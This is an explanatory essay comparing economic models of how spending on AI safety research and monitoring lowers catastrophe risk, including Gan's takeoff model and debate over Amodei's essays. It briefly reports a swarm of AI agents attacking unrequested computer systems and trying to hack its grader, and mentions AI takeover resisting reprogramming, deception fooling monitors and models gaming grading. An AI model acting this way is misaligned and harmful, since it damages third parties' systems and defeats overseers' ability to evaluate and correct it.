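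A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't measure effectiveness. The 1.3 million deaths happened despite the lost output, and we would need to know how many more people would have died without that 4 percent loss. People at least had good reason to think that avoiding others would protect them from a virus. Lashkari makes the related point that the deaths and the costs of prevention were clear for Covid-19, while for AI it is less clear what society would be investing in.

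People who stayed at home during the pandemic also protected themselves more than they protected strangers. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) argues that this makes Covid-19 a poor guide to spending on AI risk. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country as much as itself, so each has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that governments will spend close to the amounts in the model.

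Chevalier prefers a comparison with defence against asteroids, which can also kill people everywhere. By Chevalier's rough calculation, the United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024. Chevalier guesses that the work halved the risk, lowering the chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, and generously puts the total cost at $3 billion. Across 340 million people, that reduction saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each. If returns to this spending are constant, the government has acted as if a life were worth a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use over the same horizon. Most of the public wants more. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults said that asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority.

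The low spending may mean that people care less about extinction than the value of a statistical life implies, or only that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier expects the probability of an AI disaster to be even harder to judge, because it is subjective. The technology for preventing one is also much less well defined than the technology for deflecting asteroids, which NASA showed could work in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

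## Other shapes for the link between spending and risk

On Jones's exponential curve, each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining removable risk. Other researchers have proposed curves on which the first dollars reduce risk far more than on Jones's, and others on which they reduce it so little that a small safety budget is worse than none.

### Constant elasticity

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the danger from technology as a whole over centuries, where Jones studied AI over a decade. By a catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Their hazard rate is

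δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of this potential, and the rest, 1 − x, goes to safety. (Jones's function used x for spending instead.) The safety share includes both money spent on protection and production that people forgo because a government bans it. The constant δ̄ sets the scale, α determines how fast new technology adds danger, and β determines how strongly sacrifices reduce it.

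The elasticity of the hazard with respect to x is constant, so consuming 1 percent less lowers the hazard by about β percent, whatever the starting point. The elasticity with respect to safety spending varies widely. With β at 2, it is about 0.02 when safety takes 1 percent of output and 2 when safety takes half.

With no safety spending, the hazard is δ̄·A^α. If β is 2, as in the paper's main simulation, giving up the first 1 percent of output removes 2 percent of that hazard. If β is 86.7, the minimum that Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer from Shulman and Thornley's estimate, giving up the same 1 percent removes 58 percent. The hazard approaches zero as people give up nearly all their consumption, whereas Jones's function always leaves some risk that money cannot remove.

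Survival depends on whether β is larger than α. Suppose technology doubles what people could consume, and they put the whole gain into safety, so that A doubles and x halves. If α is 1 and β is 2, the better technology doubles the hazard and the safety spending divides it by four, so the hazard ends at half its old level. If α is 2 and β is 1, the technology quadruples the hazard and the spending only halves it, so it ends at twice its old level. Consumption C equals Ax, so the hazard is δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β. For a fixed C, this falls as technology advances only if β exceeds α. Otherwise a catastrophe is eventually certain, unless consumption shrinks towards zero.

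Even with β above α, people might not choose to spend enough on safety. In the model, a planner chooses x at each date to best balance consumption and safety. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. The parameter that Jones calls θ, and sets to 2, measures how quickly it falls. If θ is above 1, the planner cuts the hazard fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite; otherwise, the cumulative hazard grows without limit.

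Nobody has measured α or β, and they may not be constant. If today's safety methods are weak and later ones are strong, an economist who estimated β now would underestimate it and might wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable.

### Why the planner first spends nothing

On this curve the first dollar of safety spending has a limited effect. When people are poor, losing a dollar of consumption hurts a lot, and when technology is primitive, there is little hazard to remove. The planner therefore starts by spending nothing on safety (x = 1). As the economy grows, an extra dollar of consumption matters less, while the hazard and the value of the future increase, until at some date the first dollar of safety spending becomes worthwhile. The hazard rises until that date and falls afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics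 that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard reaches about 0.1 percent a year in 2024. The planner still spends nothing on safety until about 2049. From 2024 on, humanity has roughly a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

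Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the century of zero spending as potentially unappealing. It follows from the shape of the curve at x = 1. Actual spending on existential safety rose from almost nothing over the last century, while the hazard was arguably rising too. To reproduce that pattern, they multiply the hazard by (1 − (1 − x)^ε)/x, with ε between 0.5 and 1. The curve is then infinitely steep at the first dollar, so some spending is worthwhile as long as civilisation is worth preserving.

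With ε at 0.6 and β at 2, spending the first 1 percent of output removes about 7 percent of the hazard, compared with 2 percent on the old curve. The proportional difference is greater at lower budgets. Spending 0.035 percent of output, the generous estimate for AI safety today, removes 0.9 percent of the hazard on the new curve and 0.07 percent on the old one. Yet both curves give the same long-run growth rates for spending and risk, so the model's long-run predictions are almost no help in deciding whether to spend money now.

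In an earlier version of the model, which Growiec and Prettner restate, the hazard has a constant elasticity with respect to safety itself. The hazard is proportional to C^ε · H^(−β), where H is the quantity of safety goods and ε now measures the danger from consumption. Each doubling of H cuts the hazard by the same percentage. Taken literally, this makes the hazard infinite when H is zero, so the first unit of safety is always worth buying. Growiec and Prettner sensibly drop H from the formula when they consider a world that produces no safety goods, but this means the formula can't be used to estimate how much the first dollar of safety spending reduces the hazard.

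Trammell and Aschenbrenner also derive a curve from a story about redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption could cause a catastrophe, and each layer of protection fails independently with some fixed probability, so the chance that all the layers fail shrinks exponentially as people add more. This gives the hazard

δ = A · x · e^(−b(1−x)/x),

where b measures how good each layer is. Here too the planner begins by spending nothing, because the first layer has only a finite effect. Later, safety is cheaper than on the constant-elasticity curve. With the simulation's growth rate and preferences, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent on the original curve. All of this relies on the layers failing independently. If one flaw defeats several layers at once, as when the same deception fools every monitor, adding layers does much less.

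For all of these curves, the planner eventually spends almost all potential output on safety. Consumption still grows because output grows faster than the share left for consumption shrinks. In the main simulation, that share eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year while consumption rises by 0.8 percent a year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress typically lowers total risk because richer societies buy more safety. In their December 2025 revision (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. The argument in the 2024 version concerns technology advancing on all fronts under a good planner. It doesn't imply that faster progress in AI alone would be safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back particular dangerous technologies may reduce risk more than changing the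 overall pace.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Much safety spending pays for research, and a research problem may stay unsolved until someone finds the answer. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how likely extra work is to solve a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. The examples included building an economical fusion reactor and proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers.

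Suppose a safety problem might take anything from $1 billion to $10 trillion to solve, and we have no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. That range spans four factors of ten, so each has a 25 percent chance of containing the true cost. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from $1 trillion to $10 trillion adds the same 25 points, at a thousand times the price. In general, if the cost lies between a and b, the chance of success after spending z is

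ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

These returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of solving the problem. The formula fails at zero spending, where the logarithm is minus infinity, and at very high spending, where the chance would pass 100 percent. The Global Priorities Project acknowledges this and uses the even spread to model only a plausible range of difficulties, from a to b. Spending less than a achieves nothing, and spending b is certain to solve the problem.

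In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from a single problem to an area, such as a research field or a campaign for several related policies, that contains a wide range of one-off problems. AI safety seems more like such an area than a single problem.

If solving the problem is worth V, the best total budget on this curve is V/ln(b/a), provided that this amount falls well inside the range. Doubling V therefore doubles the best budget. On the exponential curve, if each year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining risk, doubling V adds just one year's worth of GDP to the best budget, however large it already was.

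The formula also implies that the more uncertain the cost is, the smaller the best budget. If the cost could lie anywhere within a factor of 100, the best budget is 22 percent of V. If the range is a factor of 10,000, the best budget falls to 11 percent, because each doubling of the budget covers a smaller part of the range.

If returns are logarithmic, extra spending achieves more on neglected problems. An extra $10 million doubles the total spent on a problem that has received $10 million, but adds 1 percent to the total for one that has received $1 billion. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) combined diminishing returns with the expectation that more people will work on existential risks in future, and concluded that earlier work is worth more, other things being equal.

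The logarithm comes from our ignorance, though, not from anything known about safety research. An engineer with good reason to think a problem will cost about $50 billion to solve should not use this curve.

### Thresholds

The Global Priorities Project gives an example where returns are not logarithmic. A project combines a task of radically unknown difficulty with a repetitive, predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. The project can't succeed before the thousandth unit, so the early returns are zero. Returns may then rise quickly if the unknown part turns out to be small compared with the known part.

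More generally, if most of the plausible costs cluster around one amount, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs steeply near that amount and then levels off. A simple formula with this shape is 1 − 2^(−z²), where z is spending divided by the median cost. Spending a tenth of the median cost gives a 0.7 percent chance of success, spending the median gives 50 percent, and spending twice the median gives 94 percent.

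Some arguments about AI suggest that safety spending has little effect below a threshold. Growiec and Prettner hold that people must solve the problem of giving AI the right goals on the first critical try, since an AI that had already taken over would not let anyone reprogram it. If that is correct, a method that is nearly good enough may protect nobody, and spending on it achieves little until it is complete. Other protections work on their own. A monitor that catches a fifth of dangerous actions is useful even if no one ever builds a better one. When a budget covers many measures with thresholds at different levels, the total effect rises fairly smoothly with spending.

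If the whole curve is S-shaped, a government that spends a little and expands only if it sees results will stop too soon, because the early money achieves almost nothing. Ten governments that each fund a tenth of the necessary work may achieve nothing if they duplicate one another, when one joint programme would have succeeded. The threshold for getting results can also be so high that the right budget is zero.

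### The 37 percent rule for computer security

Companies face a milder version of the budget problem when they decide how much to spend on protecting their data. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model of this decision that gives a spending limit even if the firm doesn't know exactly how effective its spending is. The model covers one firm and one set of information, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes it as a static framework with constant parameters.

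Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z, v)) · L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers S, at a diminishing rate, and that enough spending brings it as close to zero as the firm likes. They work out two families of curves, v/(az + 1)^b and v^(az+1), where a and b are constants describing the security technology. On both, the first dollar has a finite effect, so a firm may do best to spend nothing, and the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $1 million should spend at most $368,000. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb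 taught, summarised the advice as spending only a small fraction of the expected loss.

The exponential curve shows where the 1/e comes from. Suppose spending z removes a fraction 1 − e^(−kz) of an expected loss V. The firm should stop spending when its last dollar saves one dollar, which happens at z = ln(kV)/k. That is a share ln(kV)/(kV) of the loss, which never exceeds 1/e. As k grows, the share rises and then falls, as Jones's best budgets did when ξ grew.

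The rule is therefore a useful check on AI safety budgets that assume an exponential curve. In Jones's baseline case, the limit is 37 percent of $50,000 per person, or about $18,000, so the printed budget of $134,000 is too high for any value of ξ.

The second of the two families, v^(az+1), has the odd implication that spending does little when a breach is almost certain. Spending that lowers a 50 percent chance of a breach to 25 percent would lower a 99 percent chance only to 98 percent, so a firm with almost hopeless security should spend little or nothing on it. If the same curve applied to AI, someone who thought catastrophe nearly certain should spend less than someone who put the chance at 50 percent. Under the first family, a given budget removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases, so the more pessimistic person should spend more.

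Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit holds for every curve that meets their conditions. It doesn't. The first counterexamples came from Kjell Hausken, who used S-shaped curves among others and so dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found one that keeps that assumption. Willemson considers threats that a firm can eliminate completely by spending an amount B, with remaining vulnerability

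v · (1 − z/B)^k for z below B, and zero above it.

For the least favourable B, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1), which is 44 percent when k is 3 and approaches 50 percent as k falls to 2. If k may fall below 2, which breaks only a technical smoothness condition, the share approaches 100 percent as k approaches 1. The curve is then almost a straight line, so each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. If complete protection costs slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should therefore buy nearly all of it.

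The mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov independently found that the rule holds if S is log-convex in spending, as *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains. This means that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The exponential curve just meets this condition, because each dollar removes the same percentage. Willemson's curve fails it because the percentage rises as the firm gets close to complete protection. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, accepts that the 37 percent rule can fail when the condition is not met.

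Whether that condition holds for AI is as uncertain as effectiveness itself. The percentage could rise with spending if early safety research makes later research more productive, or if the last few safeguards block the last routes to catastrophe. In either case, the limit would not apply.

### Pricing complete safety

Growiec and Prettner estimate what complete safety would be worth, which avoids having to choose a curve for safety spending. They compare a world with risky AI to one where AI is certainly safe and consumption grows rapidly forever, and calculate what share of consumption people in the safe world could permanently lose and still be no worse off than in the risky one. When the risk is a 10 percent chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over, that share is 87.5 percent.

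For this case, their calculation reduces to a short formula. The share that people would give up is

1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ)),

where p is the risk of extinction, g is the growth rate with safe AI, ρ is the discount rate, and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life would have no value. The 87.5 percent figure assumes growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, and their results imply a C₀ of 47,000. With growth of 5 percent a year, the answer is 71 percent.

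The formula contains no term for how spending lowers p, so the 87.5 percent is only an upper limit on what to spend. Still, their conclusion that the world underinvests in AI safety requires only a modest assumption about effectiveness. On their figures, permanently giving up 1 percent of consumption is worthwhile if it lowers the 10 percent risk by about 0.05 percentage points, or one two-hundredth of it. Many people who work on AI safety would expect that spending to lower the risk by at least that much. But their model can't determine whether the right budget is 1 percent or 50 percent, because that depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

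### Three curves through one point

An example shows how much the shape of the link between spending and risk can matter on its own. Suppose people face a 5 percent risk of extinction over a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. If a remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption, as in the corrected version of Jones's model, removing the full 2.5 percentage points is worth 3 years of consumption per person.

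Let z be total safety spending over the decade, measured in years of GDP, so that z = 1 means 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Each year of GDP costs people one year of consumption. If spending removes a fraction f(z) of the removable risk, the net gain per person, in years of consumption, is

3 · f(z) − z.

Suppose everyone also agrees that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If z is spending in years of GDP, the exponential curve 1 − 2^(−z), the S-shaped curve 1 − 2^(−z²) and the curve z/(1 + z) all pass through that point. The last is nearly logarithmic around it, so doubling spending from half a year's GDP to one year's removes a further sixth of the removable risk, and doubling it again to two years' removes another sixth.

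| Curve | Benefit per dollar at 1% of GDP a year | Benefit of the next dollar at 10% of GDP a year | Best budget, percent of GDP a year | Removable risk eliminated at the best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 1 − 2^(−z) | $2.01 | $1.04 | 10.6 | 52% |
| Near-logarithmic, z/(1 + z) | $2.73 | $0.75 | 7.3 | 42% |
| S-shaped, 1 − 2^(−z²) | $0.21 | $2.08 | 16.7 | 86% |

The exponential budget is higher here than the 8.3 percent that the corrected version of Jones's model gave for a 5 percent risk. This is because in Jones's model each further cut in consumption lowers well-being by more than the last, while in this example every dollar spent lowers it by the same amount.

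The best budget on the S-shaped curve is more than twice the best budget on the near-logarithmic curve. A purely logarithmic curve can also pass through the same point. If the cost of a solution could lie anywhere from a hundredth of a year's GDP to a hundred years' GDP, the best budget on that curve is only 3.3 percent of GDP a year.

The 37 percent rule would cap spending at 11 percent of GDP a year in this example. The exponential and near-logarithmic budgets stay under that cap, but the S-shaped budget exceeds it because each additional dollar on that curve removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before.

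The S-shaped curve also means that any budget below about 5.3 percent of GDP a year costs more than it gains. The worst choice is about 2.5 percent, which removes only 4 percent of the removable risk. The next dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit at both the worst budget and the best, so an economist who looked only for the point where marginal cost equals marginal benefit could recommend the worst one. Checking whether that budget is better than spending nothing would catch the mistake.

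If safety is a single problem that money either solves or doesn't, each of the three curves represents a different set of beliefs about its price. The median price is one year's GDP on all three. The price has an 80 percent chance of falling between 0.11 and 9 years' GDP on the near-logarithmic curve, between 0.15 and 3.3 on the exponential curve, and between 0.39 and 1.8 on the S-shaped curve. Three experts with the same best guess of the price could therefore recommend very different budgets because they differ in how sure they are.

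The three curves meet at spending of 10 percent of GDP a year, where the net gain is half a year of consumption per person, so that budget is better than nothing on all three. Whether it should be larger or smaller depends on the curve. At that level, the next dollar is worth $2.08 on the S-shaped curve, so spending should rise a lot, and 75 cents on the near-logarithmic curve, so spending should fall.

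## Safety knowledge that accumulates versus protection bought each year

The curves so far relate risk to total spending, regardless of timing. Timing matters because some safety spending protects people only while it continues. If a company stops paying staff to review its AI agents' actions, that protection ends the same day, but it would keep what its safety researchers have already discovered even if it stopped paying them. In economists' terms, the review is a flow, which the company must keep buying, and the knowledge is a stock, which builds up over time.

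In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the hazard in any year depends on how much consumption people give up for safety that year, so if they stopped for a year, the hazard would return at once to its unprotected level. Jones adds up ten years of safety spending before a single random draw determines whether a catastrophe occurs, so a dollar spent in the first year reduces the risk exactly as much as a dollar spent in the tenth.

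Unlike guards and monitors, research results are also cheap to copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), hopes that companies will adopt the safety techniques that others publish.

### A two-period example

Suppose people use AI for two five-year periods. Without protection, the cumulative hazard is 0.02 in the first period and 0.10 in the second, when the systems are more capable. A government has $100 billion to spend once. It can buy five years of monitoring, which halves the hazard while it runs, or research that halves the hazard from then on.

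| What the $100 billion buys | Hazard removed, first period | Hazard removed, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in the first period | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Monitoring in the second period | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Research in the first period | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Research in the second period | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Funders should save monitoring money for the dangerous period, when it does five times as much good, but spend research money early. Early research removes as much hazard as monitoring in both periods would, at half the price.

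However, early research has only a small advantage over late research here, and either of two changes reverses it. If only half of the early knowledge applies to the later systems, early research cuts the second period's hazard by 29 percent instead of 50, and its total falls to 0.039, which makes waiting better. Early research is better only if at least 74 percent of the knowledge carries over. Waiting is also better if improved models make research productive enough that the same money buys at least a third more knowledge in the second period.

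### Workers and scientists in Aschenbrenner's model

Aschenbrenner's first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2019 draft that became a Global Priorities Institute working paper in 2020, combines a stock with a flow. People are either scientists or ordinary workers, and each group divides its time between work on consumption and work on safety. Scientists produce lasting ideas, which workers use to make goods that last only for the current period. Safety goods include laboratory containment and pollution control. The 2024 version, written with Trammell, uses a different model.

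The output of safety goods is B^α · L, where B is the stock of safety ideas and L is the number of workers making safety goods. Knowledge makes each worker more productive, but a society that dismissed all its safety workers would lose all its protection, however much its scientists had learned.

As in Growiec and Prettner's restatement, the hazard is proportional to C^ε · H^(−β), with C for total consumption and H for total safety goods. Whether safety can keep up depends on a race between two effects of population growth. More people produce more of both kinds of goods, which raises the hazard if ε is larger than β. More people also means more scientists, whose ideas make each safety worker more productive. In the long run, safety goods per person grow R times as fast as the population. Aschenbrenner's formula for R is αλ/(1−φ), where λ describes how much extra scientists add to the flow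 of ideas and φ how much old ideas help in finding new ones. (This φ has nothing to do with Jones's removable share.)

If the population grows at rate n, its growing scale raises the hazard at the rate (ε − β)n. Even if nearly everyone works on safety, better ideas can lower the hazard only at the rate βRn. Safety can therefore keep up only if

(ε − β)/β < R.

Aschenbrenner takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for R from earlier research on economic growth. The draft's illustrative simulation sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, so the left side is 0.33 and safety can keep up for any R in that range. If ε were 0.75 and β 0.4, the left side would be 0.875, and safety could keep up if R were 1 but not if it were 0.5. Where safety can't keep up, catastrophe is eventually certain. Stopping population growth would not help, because safety ideas would stop growing too and the hazard would stay high.

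When ε is larger than β, passing the test is not enough for survival, because the hazard still grows without limit if society keeps a fixed share of its people in safety work. Society has to keep moving people from consumption to safety, and, as in the 2024 version, a planner does this fast enough only if Jones's θ is above 1.

These parameters have little evidence behind them. Aschenbrenner looked for good data on safety spending and found none. In the draft, he infers that ε probably exceeds β because technological danger seems to have grown over the past century while safety efforts grew as a share of output. The range for R describes research across the whole economy, and he applies it to safety research because he has no reason to think safety research differs.

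Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quoted in 2020 under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also objected that the model treats policy on existential risk as one decision that humanity makes together to maximise its welfare. The objection undermines the prediction that richer societies will spend enough on safety, but it doesn't affect the condition on R, which concerns what humanity could achieve even with perfect cooperation.

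### Gan's stock of safety knowledge

Gan models the takeoff period, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The period lasts 18 months if a lab keeps its usual division of compute, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

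Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s).

Here σ(F) is safety productivity, the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 percent share when the best model has capability F. The factor y(s) adjusts this for other shares of compute, s, and equals 1 at 5 percent. The hazard of losing control over AI is

[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The terms in brackets give the hazard without any safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction that remains once the lab has knowledge S. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge lowers the hazard along an exponential curve like Jones's, but here no part of the hazard is irreducible. Unlike Aschenbrenner's safety ideas, this knowledge would keep protecting people even if all safety work stopped.

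In Gan's main scenario, σ is constant. A month of research at the usual share adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Eight months halve the later hazard, and a year removes 64 percent of it. Over the full 18 months, knowledge lowers the final hazard from 5.6 a month to 1.2. At that rate, a catastrophe still has about a 70 percent chance of happening within a month.

### State hazard and step hazard

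The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger from having a model of a given capability in use. Each month of use gives the model more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) · dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Its total depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Gan takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

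Slowing down therefore raises the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Suppose an advance in capability takes six months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.06 for the whole advance. Without safety research, the state hazard adds up to 0.06 over the six months, and the cumulative hazard is 0.12. At half speed the advance takes twelve months, so the state hazard doubles to 0.12 and the cumulative hazard rises to 0.18.

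The extra time helps only if people learn something useful. If knowledge grows at Gan's usual rate, the advance itself still carries more hazard at half speed (0.112) than at full speed (0.094). But the lab finishes it with twice as much knowledge, which removes 64 percent of later hazard instead of 40 percent. In this example, slowing down lowers total hazard if later hazard would be more than about 0.08 without that knowledge.

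Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute then stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A complete 12-month pause at the start instead lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab afterwards moves faster through the later levels, where state hazard is highest. This result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing makes each step riskier, the pause could raise the probability of catastrophe.

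### What a month buys and what money buys

For the effect of extra compute, Gan uses the formula

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05).

At safety's usual share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns some things just by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share.

| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed per month | Months to halve later hazard |
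|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| 5% (usual) | 1 | 8.3% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 2.9 |

Doubling safety's share speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and using all the lab's chips speeds it up 2.74 times. Gan lists the 5 percent share, the even split and the square root as illustrative parameters, not measurements. Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure so that a one-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, two figures based on the AI Futures Project's judgement.

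In this fit, the two judgements determine how much a month of research achieves but not how much extra compute would add, because safety keeps its usual 5 percent share of compute in the one-year pause, and y is 1 at that share whatever the rest of the formula looks like. If all of the learning depended on safety's share, doubling that share would speed learning up by 41 percent, and giving safety all the compute would make it 4.5 times as fast. If only a tenth of the learning depended on it, the same changes would speed learning up by 4 percent and make it 1.35 times as fast. Both versions fit the judgements equally well, but they imply very different returns on a larger safety budget.

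If safety knowledge accumulates, the elasticity of risk also depends on when it is measured. Under Gan's formula, a lab that raises its safety compute by 1 percent learns 0.25 percent faster. The hazard is 0.02 percent lower than it would have been after one month, and 0.39 percent lower after 18 months. An economist who measured the elasticity soon after a budget increase would get a figure close to Jones's guess of 0.01 and miss most of the eventual effect.

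Money is also a poor substitute for time in both models. In Gan's model, using twenty times the usual compute cuts the time needed to halve the hazard from eight months to three. In Aschenbrenner's, if λ is 0.5, doubling the number of safety scientists produces only 41 percent more new ideas a year. Such diminishing returns seem realistic for research in which people must see the result of one experiment before designing the next. If so, a government that waits for clear danger can't make up for the lost years by then spending heavily.

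### When to do the research

Gan works out the value of pausing capability research for a month, assuming that the lab afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway. The cumulative hazard saved is roughly

m · A − w,

where m is the knowledge that the month adds, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from operating the current model for another month. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so the month saves 0.117. Later, less hazard lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous. A pause that starts after month 15.9 does more harm than good. Moving the freed research compute into safety extends this limit only to month 16.7.

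In a companion paper, Gan finds another reason to do safety research early. The speed of learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, and total compute doubles every six months. A month of learning therefore uses eight times as much compute at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, and by then customers would get more value from that compute.

The best timing in Aschenbrenner's simulation is nearly the opposite. Society first moves workers into safety, and scientists only later, because people become more willing to give up consumption as they get richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions in the companion paper: customers' losses count the same at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff period, and learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. The second seems the most doubtful. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, knowledge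 gained near its end can still protect against a lot.

Early research also loses some of its appeal if its results do not apply to later models. To represent this, Gan subtracts a loss from the growth of knowledge:

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S.

Safety knowledge now fades as capability advances, at a rate set by d, but does not fade during a pause. Gan combines this loss with the possibility that stronger models make safety research more productive. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability research to safety. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in each case.

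| Safety productivity by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives the takeoff period | Best month to start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

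Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes apply, and even then pausing immediately is just 3 percentage points worse. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the gap grows to about 6 points. Losing half of the knowledge is much worse than bad timing, with a loss of at least 12 points in the 18-month scenario. The value of safety research therefore depends more on how well its results carry over to stronger models than on its timing.

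Gan's assumption that safety knowledge loses value gradually may be too optimistic. If developers switch to a different kind of model, methods for reading the internal workings of the old kind could become useless all at once. Some researchers also expect current methods to fail beyond a certain level of capability. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, thinks that better grading of models' work and ways to stop models from gaming the grading will help for the next few generations (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during a period of very rapid progress.

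If that is right, the most valuable safety research can't start until late in the takeoff period. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months, which leaves very little time to find and use such a solution.

### Whether today's models make safety research more productive

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety research has recently become far more productive. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn how to align later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

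The claim about 2023 is convincing. Researchers can hardly study how AI agents conspire until some agents do. Some did in one of the events that prompted the essay, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack into the program grading it. In Gan's terms, σ(F) was probably close to zero for some kinds of safety research in 2023 and is higher now.

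But we can't infer from an increase since 2023 how productive the research is today. Gan thinks the argument gives grounds for optimism but no number that regulators can rely on. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei also acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. That could mean that many discoveries are within easy reach, or that years of work have produced little.

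The argument could also justify waiting longer to start. If researchers learned almost nothing about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2029 from those of 2026. Gan's variants suggest that starting now would still lose only a few percentage points, but they assume productivity at most triples. The comparison with bacteria implies a much larger jump, and if another like it is coming, waiting could be worth far more than in Gan's table.

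Amodei argues in his sequel that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with him about how long this would take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that it would take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

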